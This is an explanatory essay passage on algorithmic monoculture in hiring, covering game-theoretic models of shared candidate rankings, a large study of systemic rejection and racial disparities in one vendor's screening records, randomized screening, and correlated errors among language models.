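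If the system retrains quickly, it learns from opinions it has just shaped, and views that were already over-represented gain still more influence. The paper proves that when retraining is fast enough, no range of weightings reliably improves on having no AI across the communities it considers. Separate local systems, each trained on people who know about a particular topic, improve learning in all of these communities. Replacing them with a single global system makes learning worse on at least one topic, though it may improve it on others.

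People in this model receive no new evidence after the start, so nothing outside the conversation can correct a mistaken consensus. How realistic this is depends on the subject. If an AI model gives the wrong bus time, passengers find out at the bus stop. If it is wrong about a rare drug interaction, most doctors who rely on it will never see a case that proves it wrong.

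## Two employers who share one ranking of candidates

Two firms with separate owners, budgets and recruiters can still make worse hires overall because they use the same ranking of candidates. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved this with a mathematical model of hiring. Earlier warnings about monoculture mostly concerned harm to particular applicants or shocks such as the financial crisis, when lenders with similar credit-scoring methods all misjudged their borrowers. Kleinberg and Raghavan's result concerns the average quality of decisions in normal conditions, and it can hold even when the shared algorithm is more accurate than either firm's recruiters.

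The model is a good test of whether independence matters in itself, because only the source of the two firms' advice changes. Each firm still makes its own decisions and suffers the consequences of its own bad hires.

### Why both firms buy the same list

Two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has a value that is the same for both firms, but neither firm can see it. A firm can have its own recruiter rank the candidates or buy a ranking from a vendor that sells every firm the same list. The two recruiters' errors are independent. The firms hire in random order. The first takes the top candidate on its list, and the second takes the highest-ranked candidate on its own list who is still available. Candidates accept any offer they get.

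Suppose three candidates, Ada, Ben and Cy, are worth 3, 2 and 1. A ranking makes one mistake for each pair it puts in the wrong order, so Ada–Ben–Cy has none and Cy–Ben–Ada has three. Let the probability of each ranking be proportional to *q* raised to its number of mistakes. Statisticians call this the Mallows model, and a smaller *q* means a more accurate ranking. Let *q* be 0.50 for the recruiters and 0.46 for the vendor. A recruiter then puts Ada first 57.1% of the time, and the vendor 59.8%.

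The table gives the expected value of a firm's hire, averaged over hiring first and hiring second.

| | Other firm uses its recruiter | Other firm buys the list |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiter | 2.2415 | 2.2288 |
| Firm buys the list | 2.2766 | 2.2358 |

Each firm does better by buying the list, whatever the other firm does. So both buy it and each gets 2.2358, though each would have got 2.2415 if both had kept their recruiters. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes every driver's journey longer because each driver sensibly takes it.

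The loss is only about 0.25%. Sharing the list raises the expected value of the first person hired from 2.429 to 2.472, because the vendor is more accurate, but lowers that of the second from 2.054 to 2.000. Slightly less than half of that fall occurs because the first firm chooses better and leaves weaker candidates behind, and the first firm's gain more than offsets this part. The rest occurs because the second firm reuses a list that may already have led to a bad choice.

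Sharing the vendor's list hurts the second firm when the list puts Ben first. The vendor places Cy above Ada in 21% of all its rankings, but in 32% of those that wrongly put Ben first, because a list with one mistake is more likely to contain another. In those cases, the second firm would do better to ask its own recruiter, who places Cy above Ada 24% of the time regardless of the vendor's ranking. When the list puts Ada or Cy first, the second firm does slightly better with the vendor, but not by enough to make up the difference.

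The two firms do best in total when one buys the list and the other keeps its recruiter. Their hires are then worth 4.505 together, against 4.483 with two recruiters and 4.472 with a shared list. Neither firm wants to be the one with the recruiter, though, because that firm's hire is worth only 2.2288.

### When sharing does harm, and how much

Kleinberg and Raghavan's general theorem rests on two conditions. The first is that a fresh ranking is worth having. If a committee has hired its favourite candidate and must fill a second post, it can hire the runner-up, or it can rank everyone afresh the next day and hire the best of those who remain. The condition holds if the fresh ranking leads to a better second hire on average. The second condition is that a firm hiring second prefers its rival to have used a less accurate ranking. When both conditions hold, however accurate recruiters are,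 there is some more accurate shared ranking that both firms will choose even though it leaves them jointly worse off.

The theorem establishes the paradox only for some values of the vendor's *q*, and in the example the range is narrow. With recruiters at 0.50, *q* must lie between about 0.450 and 0.468. If the vendor is more accurate than that, the firms gain by sharing. If it is less accurate, a firm whose rival has bought the list is better off keeping its recruiter, so the firms don't both buy it. The largest loss in the range is just under half a percent.

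The effect of sharing a ranking also depends on what kind of mistakes rankings contain. Under the Mallows model, the two conditions always hold. Kleinberg and Raghavan also proved them for three candidates whose values recruiters perceive with Gaussian (bell-curve) errors, or with Laplacian errors, which are more often very large. With fifteen candidates and Laplacian errors, however, they found a case where a firm hiring second would prefer its rival's list to an equally accurate independent one. The Plackett–Luce model fills each place on the list by a lottery weighted towards the better remaining candidates. Because each place is already a fresh draw, a second ranking adds nothing and sharing has no effect.

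The largest specific loss Kleinberg and Raghavan report is about 4%, for three candidates with Gaussian errors. Such percentages depend on what counts as zero value. In the 4% example, the candidates' values are centred on zero, as they might be if value meant what a worker produces minus the wage. If Ada, Ben and Cy each cost 2.24 to employ, the firms would on average make a tiny profit with their own recruiters and a tiny loss with the shared list. Kleinberg and Raghavan can construct cases in which sharing turns a gain into a loss in this way, so the percentage loss has no general upper limit.

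They also used a computer to test cases with more firms. With three firms and four candidates, they found a case in which each firm gets about 0.551 from the shared ranking but would have got 0.552 from its own recruiter. With five firms that hire in a fixed order, the first should always use the shared ranking if it is more accurate. The best choice for the later firms varies in complicated ways, but when the shared ranking is only slightly more accurate, all four do best with their own evaluators.

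Kleinberg and Raghavan warn that such harm might be hard to notice while it was happening. In the example, someone comparing the two systems would need records of more than 100,000 hires under each to have a good chance of detecting the difference, even if she could measure every employee's value exactly. This supports the claim that errors can go uncorrected for longer, but the loss seems too small to be alarming, since a firm would gain overall if dismissing its recruiters saved 1% of its wage bill.

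### What happens with many firms

The benefit of independence can be much larger when there are many firms. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models a market with a very large number of applicants and fewer jobs. The firms all want the same people, but applicants differ in which firms they prefer. Each firm gives each applicant a score equal to the applicant's true value plus a random error, and makes an offer to everyone who scores above a cutoff. Applicants take the offer they like best, and the cutoff settles at the level that just fills the jobs.

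When the firms score separately, an applicant needs only one score above the cutoff, so only the highest score matters. With enough scores, every applicant will have at least one that is very lucky. Suppose Alice is a better candidate than Bob, but any single firm has a 25% chance of scoring Bob higher, and errors are equally likely to fall anywhere within a fixed range. With ten firms, the chance that Bob's highest score beats Alice's is only about 1.3%. Both have probably had a score with an error near the top of that range, so the gap between their highest scores mostly reflects the true difference between them.

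Peng and Garg prove that when firms score candidates separately and the number of firms grows, the chance of getting a job approaches 1 for everyone good enough to deserve one of the places and 0 for everyone else. The firms don't need to exchange any information. If they all use one score, its errors remain however many firms there are. With enough firms, separate scoring therefore selects better people, even if each firm's scores are much less accurate than the shared one.

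The proof requires very large errors to be rare, in the sense that the upper tail of their distribution is thinner than an exponential's. *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2024) shows that the result reverses when the tail is heavy. To see why, suppose the chance that an error exceeds *x* is 1/*x*, and that Alice is worth 3 and Bob 1. If the cutoff is 5, Alice needs an error above 2 and Bob needs one above 4, so their chances at each firm are 50% and 25%. As more firms score each applicant, the cutoff has to rise, or there would be more successful applicants than jobs. At a cutoff of 100, Alice needs an error above 97 and Bob needs one above 99. Their chances are then 1.03% and 1.01%, so her extra ability hardly helps.

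In the limit, everyone has the same chance of a job, so a shared score with any accuracy would do better. With exponential errors, which lie between the two cases, the number of firms made little difference in Peng and Garg's simulations. Which case applies to real hiring depends on how large recruiters' worst errors are. Recruiters probably make only a modest error when they are too impressed by a firm handshake, but they can make an enormous one by believing a forged medical degree.

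Applicants' interests only partly match those of firms. Under a shared score, an applicant who gets one offer gets offers from every firm and can choose her favourite. Peng and Garg show that shared scoring matches applicants, on average, to firms they like more, although some strong candidates who would almost certainly have found a job under separate scoring may find none. Extra applications help only when firms score separately. If richer applicants can then afford to send more, they get more chances at a lucky score, which makes it harder for firms to pick the best people. Whether shared scoring shuts more people out of work altogether is a separate dispute, for which there are relevant data on real applicants.

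### When recruiters make the same mistakes

Raghavan, who helped create the two-firm model, has since become one of the main defenders of monoculture. He and Hedden object that both this model and Peng and Garg's assume that separate evaluators make independent errors. They point out that human recruiters share biases, and that different firms' algorithms are also likely to make correlated errors because they are trained on overlapping data and use the same résumés and LinkedIn profiles.

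The objection is strong against an effect as small as the one in the example. Suppose the second recruiter sometimes produces exactly the same ranking as the first, because the same résumé has misled both, and their rankings are otherwise independent. If the second recruiter duplicates the first's ranking more than about one time in five, the firms would do better to share the vendor's list. It would take more correlation to overturn Peng and Garg's result, because independence gives a much larger benefit there. But their argument depends on each applicant having many separate chances at a good score, and an applicant whose accent all the recruiters dislike has fewer than she appears to.

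### A limit on the loss

Kleinberg and Raghavan left open how bad the outcome could be when nobody's value is negative. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, answered the question for a more general version of the model, with any number of firms and any mixture of shared and private rankings. (Robert Kleinberg is the coauthor here, and Jon Kleinberg of the earlier paper.) In this version, the best total value the firms could achieve is never more than twice the total they get when each firm chooses its ranking in its own interest.

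The proof starts with the people whom the firms would hire under the best arrangement. When the firms act selfishly, some of these people will already have gone to another firm by the time the firm that would have hired them gets its turn. If they account for at least half of the best total, the selfish firms have together hired at least half of it. Otherwise, the people who are still available account for more than half. If a firm switched to the ranking it uses under the best arrangement, it would, on average, hire someone at least as good as the person it gets there, whenever that person was still available. Since no firm gains by switching, the firms must already be getting more than half of the best total.

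The bound requires that no candidate has a negative value and that rankings are consistent, which means roughly that any two candidates are at least as likely to appear in the right order as in the wrong one. A ranking biased against some group can violate this. If the right order is only (1 − *δ*) times as likely as the wrong one, the bound becomes

1 + 1/(1 − *δ*)²,

so a *δ* of 0.2 raises it from 2 to about 2.6, and a *δ* of 0.5 raises it to 5. With no restriction on the rankings, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms.

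Hedden and Raghavan conclude that the option to share a ranking can do only modest harm, because firms that would benefit from independent information will seek it out. A bound of two would still allow the firms to lose half of the possible value, which is not modest, but the actual loss is usually far smaller. In the example with Ada, Ben and Cy, the best arrangement is worth only 1.008 times what the selfish firms get.

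The case that comes closest to the bound is unusual. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a huge pool of candidates in which only two are any good, and those two are almost equally good. One shared list always puts the best candidate first and orders everyone else at random. Another always puts both good candidates near the top. The firms all choose the first list and miss the other good candidate, when they should all have chosen the second. They would share a list either way, so the loss comes from choosing the wrong list, not from a lack of independence.

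A more serious limitation for the argument about consolidation is that the bound takes the available rankings as given. It compares what firms do with the best they could do using existing recruiters and vendors. If firms dismiss their recruiters after years of buying the list, the best they could do also gets worse, so the ratio might be close to 1 even though the quality of hiring had fallen.

Firms also don't have to follow a shared ranking. In the sequential model they usually should, because Kleinberg and colleagues show that if the ranking is consistent and nothing else distinguishes the candidates, a firm can't do better than take the highest-ranked candidate still available. But firms that make offers at the same time may all pursue the same few people and leave jobs unfilled. Baek, Bastani and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture*, find that total welfare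 can improve drastically when firms use the algorithm's output strategically instead of simply accepting its recommendation.

### Pooling the firms' judgments

An ensemble could in principle avoid the choice between accuracy and independence. Under Peng and Garg's assumptions, for example, a central system could collect every firm's score for each applicant and give all the firms the highest one. It would then select the same people as separate scoring does. It could often do better by combining the scores differently. If the errors are Gaussian, the average score predicts an applicant's value better than the highest score does.

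Hedden and Raghavan's simulation has 1,000 candidates, whose values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The errors in each assessment have a standard deviation of 0.5. In one version, the firms take turns hiring one person each, as in the two-firm model. In the other, each firm has ten jobs and all the firms hire at once. Hedden and Raghavan score each system from 0, if the firms hire the worst possible people, to 1, if they hire the best. Averaged over 1,000 runs, the ensemble scored highest for every number of firms tested, with polyculture close behind and ordinary monoculture somewhat further back.

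The simulation understates how well ordinary monoculture would do in many real cases, because it makes the shared assessment no more accurate than each firm's own, and a firm would usually buy a shared ranking because it was better. It is also too favourable to the ensemble, because it treats firms' errors as independent. Averaging 25 firms' assessments then reduces the standard deviation of the error from 0.5 to 0.1, but if the errors have a correlation of 0.3, it falls only to about 0.29. That is still much better than a single firm's assessment, but a vendor might well match it with one good model.

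### Learning about people nobody has tried

So far, the firms have learned nothing about candidates' value, even from the people they hired. Over time, employers find out how well people perform, but only if somebody hires them. Hedden and Raghavan's argument about discovery, applied to hiring, concerns the good candidates whom nobody ever hires.

Their theorem about groups that learn separately uses a bandit problem, in which people take turns choosing between two options. Each option pays off with a fixed probability that nobody knows, and everyone starts with the same small sample of results.

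Suppose a group with a given starting sample has a 20% chance of getting stuck on the worse option because the better one had an unlucky start. If everyone shares their results, they are effectively one group, and society ends up wrong 20% of the time. If there are four groups that don't share results, all four get stuck only 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, of the time. In the other cases, somebody who could see all the groups' records would eventually learn which option was better. The theorem is therefore about how often society produces the information it needs, but people may not use that information. A stuck group stays stuck unless someone compares its records with the others', and firms seldom show rivals their staff appraisals.

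Hiring differs from this because two firms can't employ the same person. Even firms that agree on every candidate have to hire different people, so they end up trying some of the lower-ranked ones. To test whether this makes up for sharing a ranking, Hedden and Raghavan simulated 100 candidates over 200 rounds of hiring, with firms that always hired whoever looked best. Polyculture still beat ordinary monoculture, both in how well the people hired performed and in how accurately an outside observer could identify the best candidates at the end. An ensemble that pooled all the firms' initial information led to much better hires than either, and the observer could identify the best candidates about as accurately as under polyculture. The simulated firms see how every rival's employees perform, which Hedden and Raghavan admit is unrealistic.

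One standard way to make a vendor's algorithm explore is to have it rank candidates by an optimistic estimate of their value, which gives a bonus to people about whom little is known. Hedden and Raghavan cite a study by Li, Raymond and Bergman that tested this approach on interview and hiring data from a large American company. The exploring algorithm selected a more demographically diverse group than algorithms that ranked by estimated quality alone, because the estimates for minority candidates were more uncertain. An employer may not want to pay for such experiments when its rivals can hire the people who turn out well. But deliberate exploration may not be needed if employers' tastes vary, or if a few employers ignore the recommendations or enjoy taking risks. In some models, even small differences like these can produce enough exploration for everyone.

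### Who would make the independent assessments?

Hedden and Raghavan doubt whether anyone would build such an ensemble, both because it would require consulting every hiring manager and because of the expense of collecting the information each firm uses. One firm might give candidates a personality test while another studies their social media accounts. A central vendor would have to do both, and each source might add too little to what the vendor already had to be worth paying for.

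Firms would also have little reason to supply the assessments. If one of 25 firms stops contributing independent assessments to an average but still receives the result, the standard deviation of the error rises only from 0.100 to 0.102, and the firm saves the whole cost of its recruiters. Every other firm has the same incentive, and as more of them stop contributing, the ensemble turns into the ordinary monoculture that came last in the simulation. A vendor could prevent this by paying for assessments or by refusing to serve firms that don't contribute, although it would then have to check that contributors hadn't copied someone else's assessments.

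Firms have a reason to keep some recruiters of their own, since they might hire good people whom rivals overlook. But the advantage lasts only while a firm doesn't share what it learns, and an ensemble can't use information that its members withhold.

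## Four million job applications screened by one vendor

Mathematical models of shared rankings have to assume how similar employers' judgments are. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) measured that similarity in the records of pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants for other firms. The records cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The jobs ranged from investment analyst to warehouse hand. Because pymetrics assessed every applicant, the researchers could follow one person across employers, which earlier studies of hiring software could not do.

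They wanted to know whether sharing a vendor leads to systemic rejection, in which every decision-maker a person applies to rejects them. Such sharing is common. By May 2023, more than 60% of the Fortune 100, the largest American companies by revenue, used another vendor, HireVue.

### How games became a recommendation

Applicants played 12 or 16 short online games, 12 of which were the same for every position. *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, an interview with the researchers (Smith, 2026), describes one game in which players popped balloons to show how much risk they would tolerate. Other games measured traits such as processing speed, altruism and planning.

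For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 players who already did the job from a random selection of players in its own database. The model then scored each applicant between 0 and 1. Applicants who scored above 0.5 were labelled "recommend", and those who scored below it "do not recommend". The score therefore measured resemblance to current staff, which may differ from ability. If a bank had always hired cautious analysts, its model might favour caution whether or not those analysts did better work, unless the bank chose only its best performers as examples.

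On average, the models did not recommend 41.8% of applications. Bommasani and colleagues count these as rejections because each position attracted an average of 2,404 applications and recruiters could hardly read them all. That is reasonable, but the records don't include whom employers interviewed or hired, and clients used the scores in different ways. Other research has found that when there are fewer applications, recruiters short-list candidates from the bottom half of a ranking 18% to 31% of the time.

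### People whom every model turned down

Of the 35,712 people who applied to exactly four positions, 10%, or about 3,600, received no recommendation. Of the 522 who applied to exactly ten, 4%, or only about 21 people, received none. About 84% of applicants applied only once, so they could not have been screened out repeatedly.

Some people will be rejected everywhere by chance, so Bommasani and colleagues needed a baseline. Suppose Ana applies to three firms that reject 40%, 50% and 60% of their applicants. Her baseline is the chance that three randomly chosen applicants, one at each firm, would all be rejected, which is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 12%. The researchers made this calculation for each applicant's set of positions and averaged the results. If applicants are rejected everywhere more often than this average, the decisions are correlated.

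They did so at every number of applications the researchers examined. If every position rejected half its applicants and the decisions were independent, about 6% of people would be rejected everywhere after four applications and 0.1% after ten. Systemic rejection did become rarer as people applied to more positions. The decline was close to exponential, as it would be with independent decisions, but slower than chance predicts.

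Very little of this happened because two employers used the same model. Though 42 models served more than one employer, few people applied to different employers through the same one. A more likely cause is that the models used the same information about each applicant. The company stored the results of the games and reused them for 330 days, so if someone played badly because a baby was crying in the next room, that result counted in their applications to every client during that time. Models that gave similar weight to the same games would then produce similar scores. Buying a separately trained model would not protect an employer from this problem if the model used the same results.

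However, rejections can be correlated even when recruiters' errors are independent. If half of all applicants are strong and half are weak, and each recruiter independently rejects 30% of the strong ones and 70% of the weak ones, then each recruiter rejects half of applicants overall. After four applications, about 12% of people have been rejected everywhere, twice the 6% that the baseline predicts, because the recruiters can all partly see who is weak. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of how well anyone would have done the job, so they can't separate this harmless agreement from a shared mistake.

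Their comparison with an earlier study doesn't settle the matter either. Between 2019 and 2021 the economists Kline, Rose and Walters sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. When Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed the responses, they found a rate of systemic rejection close to what independent decisions would produce. They suggest that the excess in the pymetrics data may therefore be specific to centralized screening. But Kline and colleagues had designed their résumés to be about equally appealing, apart from details such as names and club memberships. That removed most of the differences in quality that competent recruiters would agree on, so the result is weak evidence that the same companies would decide independently about real applicants.

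The reanalysis also had to treat résumés that shared a name and certain other details as one person, even though their addresses differed. Only 124 of these reconstructed applicants had exactly ten applications. Four of them, or 3.2%, heard from no company, against a baseline of 6.4%. That baseline is high because companies contacted only about a quarter of applicants, whereas pymetrics recommended more than half.

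### Whether applying more widely would help

To test whether rejected applicants had simply chosen unsuitable jobs, Bommasani and colleagues asked pymetrics to score 1,000 randomly chosen applicants with every applicable model, and obtained results for 939 people and 495 models. Each of the 939 received at least 52 recommendations, from about 11% of the models.

Nobody applies to 495 jobs, so the researchers also simulated a more realistic search. For each person, they built a pool of models that shared at least one applicant with a model that had assessed that person, assuming that people who apply for the same job have similar interests. The pools contained 145 models on average, and the researchers drew from them at random to simulate applications. Each person had to make 25 applications before fewer than 0.1% of people failed everywhere, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

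The least fortunate applicants face worse odds than these averages. If the person with 52 recommendations applied through ten models picked at random from all 495, the chance of getting no recommendation would be about one in three. With 25 models, it would still be about 6%. Some of the 52 models would be for jobs that person couldn't do or didn't want, and a recommendation only gets an application to a recruiter.

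These were small models that one vendor built for particular jobs, and the results may not carry over to foundation models that read résumés. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' own summary, notes that vendors are now building tools from language models and agents. Because pymetrics trained its models on different clients' employees, rejections might be more correlated if many employers instead gave the same foundation model similar instructions. But an applicant can rewrite a résumé between applications, whereas pymetrics's applicants had to wait 330 days to play its games again.

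### Racial disparities that the average hid

US regulators use the four-fifths rule to look for adverse impact, which occurs when employers select a group's members at less than 80% of the rate of the most-selected group and the gap is statistically significant. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier reported no such gap across the company's applications, and the pooled figures in the new study are consistent with that. The models recommended 58.3% of applications from White people, 56.8% from Hispanic people, 53.3% from Asian people and 52.5% from Black people. The lowest rate is 90% of the highest.

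The rule is meant for individual jobs, though, and when Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, they found many that failed it.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 10.62% | 5.32% |
| Members of the group who applied to at least one such position | 30.70% | 18.53% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to such positions | 25.87% | 14.74% |
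| Extra recommendations if these positions had matched the top group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

The figures cover positions where at least 30 applicants stated their race, and they include a correction for the false alarms that come from testing so many positions. About 60% of applicants didn't state their race, so the researchers expect the true numbers to be higher.

In an example from Stanford HAI, a tool favours Black applicants for warehouse jobs and disfavours them for finance jobs, so the two gaps cancel out in the average. Only four positions in the actual data showed adverse impact on White applicants, so gaps were probably hidden more by being averaged with positions that had little or no gap. Suppose the tool recommends 58% of both Black and White applicants at nine positions, but 30% of Black applicants and 60% of White applicants at a tenth. If all ten attract equal numbers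 from each group, the pooled rates are 55.2% and 58.2%. The Black rate is then 95% of the White rate overall, though it is only half the White rate at the tenth position.

The models never received applicants' names or races. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told Smith she suspects that the games picked up behavior that varies with race and that the models learned from workforces that weren't very diverse. The study has no causal evidence for either explanation. Adverse impact alone also doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. Human screening can be discriminatory too. According to Bommasani and colleagues, Kline and colleagues found discrimination against distinctively Black names in 7% of positions, although the two studies' measures aren't comparable.

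### Whether a shared system makes errors easier to find

Hedden and Raghavan suggest that discrimination may be easier to detect under a monoculture, because hiring outcomes depend on one algorithm instead of a complicated interaction among many. The pymetrics study supports them to some extent. One company held comparable records for 156 employers, and it could rerun its models to assess 939 people for hundreds of jobs they hadn't applied for. Nobody could have asked recruiters at 156 firms to do the same.

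But the findings appeared in 2026, more than three years after the last of the decisions, and only because pymetrics agreed to share its data. An employer could have checked its own positions for racial disparities, but it couldn't see what happened to its rejected applicants elsewhere. Applicants knew that they had been rejected everywhere, but not whether the same vendor's models were responsible. The federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law collects workforce statistics, but it can't use them to link one person's applications to different employers. It also has no authority over systemic rejection for reasons other than a legally protected trait, such as how people play a balloon-popping game.

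A badly designed audit can do harm by reassuring people. Bana told Smith that buyers tend to accept an audited product without question. A New York City law passed in 2021 requires bias audits of hiring software, but the official example appears to merge data across positions and employers, which is how the disparities at pymetrics were hidden. Bommasani and colleagues want auditors to report each position separately and legislators to consider requiring vendors to give researchers access. They worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from volunteering data, which is a real danger if openness brings pymetrics bad publicity that its more secretive competitors avoid.

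So a shared system can produce much better evidence than separate recruiters do, but leave fewer people able to use it. Which effect is larger depends mostly on who is allowed to see the records.

### Exclusion when the number of jobs is fixed

Kathleen Creel, a philosopher who also co-wrote the study, argues that systemic rejection is wrong even when it doesn't follow racial lines. Hedden and Raghavan describe an unpublished manuscript in which she argues that people whom every employer screens out could reasonably object to the whole arrangement if a cheap alternative would shut out fewer people. In her view, an applicant has had a chance only if a human considers the application.

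Hedden and Raghavan reply that if the numbers of jobs and candidates are fixed, the same number of people end up without work however firms screen them. Suppose 100 people apply to four firms, each of which interviews 50 of them and hires ten. If all four firms use the same screen, 50 people get no interviews, compared with only about six if the firms screen independently. Either way, the firms hire 40 people, which leaves 60 without work.

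They see little value in extra interviews that don't lead to a job, beyond some practice and encouragement. They also reject Creel's account of what a chance is. They argue that a sports team that misses the playoffs had a chance to win the championship when the season began, and that an applicant similarly had a chance before the software scored the application.

This argument is convincing about the number of people without jobs, and the pymetrics study gives no reason to doubt it. The models in that study recommended anyone who reached a fixed score, so they could in principle have recommended everyone without creating any vacancies. But the number of people in work could still vary somewhat, since firms that all pursue the same candidates may leave posts unfilled. Bommasani and colleagues also suggest that repeated rejection may drive some people out of the labor force.

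The harm also depends on who is left without work and for how long. Two people who are each unemployed for six months are probably better off, taken together, than if one worked all year and the other not at all. Savings run out, and Bommasani and colleagues cite research showing that employers are less likely to interview people who have been out of work for a long time. A shared screen that keeps rejecting the same people could therefore do more harm without raising the unemployment rate.

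Hedden and Raghavan doubt that a shared algorithm would keep rejecting the same people. They argue that a decent algorithm responds to new credentials and recent performance, so its rankings will change from year to year. Separate algorithms can also keep leaving out the same person. Suppose one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C, another ranks them C, B, A, and each hires its favourite. If both firms reverse their rankings the following year, B is still unemployed. In practice, though, pymetrics's system is a reason to worry about shared screens, because it stored applicants' game results for up to 330 days, and a new qualification would not have changed them in that time.

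Hedden and Raghavan think that whether a monoculture is more likely to shut out a whole racial group depends on what one assumes about the algorithms. If every available algorithm puts some group at the bottom, sharing one guarantees that that group will lose out. If none does, sharing one guarantees that no group is entirely excluded, whereas separate algorithms could still exclude one by accident.

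### Screening by lottery

Creel's preferred remedy is for each employer to randomize some of its decisions. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) bases the case for this on the philosopher John Broome's theory of fairness. Broome holds that when several people have a claim to something that can't be divided, such as a kidney, someone whose claim is only slightly weaker than another's should still have some chance of getting it. He therefore proposes a lottery in which people with stronger claims have better odds.

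It seems wrong for a lottery among all applicants to give a kidney to a patient with a 1% chance of surviving with it when another has a 99% chance, so Jain and colleagues also propose a partial lottery. An employer with 40 interviews might offer 20 to the top 20 applicants, then draw the other 20 from the next 40, with better odds for higher scores. In one of their simulations, this reduced the expected quality of those selected by about 2% and systemic rejection by more than 20% when there were more than two employers. Each employer has to make its own draw, because a single lottery run by a vendor for all its clients would only change which applicants are rejected everywhere.

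Randomizing some decisions can reduce accuracy less when the predictions are unreliable. Jain and colleagues used Swiss records to predict which unemployed people would still be out of work a year later, so that a job-search program could help them. They trained 11 versions of a model on different random samples of the data. People whom all 11 versions placed in the neediest quarter received a place automatically, and those whom only some versions placed there entered a weighted lottery. With one type of model, the lottery allocated nearly a third of the places, but the share of places going to people who stayed unemployed fell only from 64.3% to 64.1%.

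Hedden and Raghavan object that Broome finds it plausible that weaker claims should get a chance, but never argues for it. Fairness may instead require giving a job to whoever has the strongest claim to it. Even if Broome is right, they add, a more random system isn't necessarily fairer. If two people ought to have a 90% and a 10% chance, a system that always picks the first comes closer to that than a coin toss. A monoculture could also use a lottery. Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pluralism*, favour a different remedy, relieving the bottlenecks themselves so that fewer opportunities depend on passing any one algorithm.

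The need to learn about untried candidates is a better argument for some randomness, and it doesn't depend on Broome or on the number of jobs. Bana advises employers to regularly let a random subset of applicants past the screen and see how they fare. For a position with 2,404 applications and the average rejection rate, the software would reject about 1,005 people. Passing 50 of them to recruiters would add less than 4% to the roughly 1,399 it recommended. Recruiters shouldn't know which applicants these are, or they may reject them because the software did.

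## Whether models from different developers make different mistakes

An employer worried about mistakes in one developer's model can buy from another developer, and a bank can choose a Google model because its rival uses one from OpenAI. A customer whom the rival's model misjudges may then get a correct decision from the bank. How likely this is depends on whether the two models misjudge different people. The developers work separately and compete for the same buyers, but they train their models on much of the same public text and use similar methods.

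### How often models choose the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). Most of their data came from two public leaderboards that rank models by their answers to multiple-choice exam questions. One, run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, most with ten options. The other, Stanford's HELM, includes many proprietary models and had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions with four options each.

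Two good models will agree on most questions because both are right. Kim and colleagues therefore looked only at the questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often the two picked the same wrong option. On HELM they did so 60% of the time on average, whereas random picks among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. On Hugging Face the figure was 42%, against 12.7% for random picks. All the pairs on Hugging Face and 97.5% of those on HELM agreed more often than they would by chance.

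On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models. A customer who bought both to guard against each other's mistakes would have gained almost no protection.

Random picking is a weak baseline, though, because exam writers try to include tempting wrong answers. Suppose that of everyone who gets a question wrong, 75% choose one option, 15% another and 10% the last. Two students who each get it wrong independently will then choose the same wrong answer with probability 0.75² + 0.15² + 0.10², or about 60%. So the HELM figure shows that models tend to choose the same wrong answers, but people might do so just as often.

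Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well the résumé fitted the job description in 1,800 pairings, and rated 450 of these by hand. They counted any difference between a model's rating and the human one as the model's error. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different developers had a correlation of about 0.65. Part of that correlation may come from the human ratings, which Kim and colleagues acknowledge are subjective. If a human rater undervalues a résumé, every model that rates it correctly appears to overvalue it. If the rater's errors vary as much as each model's, two models whose true errors are unrelated will show a correlation of 0.5.

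Kim and colleagues simulated a job market, which helps show what these correlations mean for applicants. Each firm interviews the top quarter of the same applicants for the same job. If all the firms used one model, 75% of applicants would get no interview, however many firms there were. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would get none. When each of the 20 firms used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants presumably didn't suit the job, so the comparison with random ranking exaggerates the harm. Using different models still prevented most of the exclusion that a single model would have caused.

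### Better models agree more when they are wrong

Kim and colleagues used a regression to estimate what makes two models agree on wrong answers. The table gives the results for the two leaderboards.

| Agreement when both models are wrong | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Two models of average accuracy from different developers | 39.8% | 60.2% |
| Added by a shared developer | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
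| Added by a shared base architecture | 7.6 points | no data |
| Added if both models' accuracy is one standard deviation above average | 5.0 points | 13.5 points |

Models of similar size also agreed more often. On Hugging Face, whose models are open, a shared origin matters more than accuracy, but it matters much less on HELM. Two average models from one developer on HELM would agree on about 62% of the questions both missed, while two strong models from different developers would agree on about 74%. Most organizations want strong models, so choosing models from different developers may do little to make their remaining errors different.

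There may be innocent reasons why strong models agree more often when both are marked wrong. A strong model gets the easy questions right, so the ones it misses are more likely to contain a clever trap. The official key may also be wrong on some questions, in which case two excellent models would agree because both were right. Strong models also make fewer mistakes, so they can agree more often when both are wrong and still be wrong together less often. An applicant cares about the total number of joint mistakes, which depends on accuracy as well as agreement.

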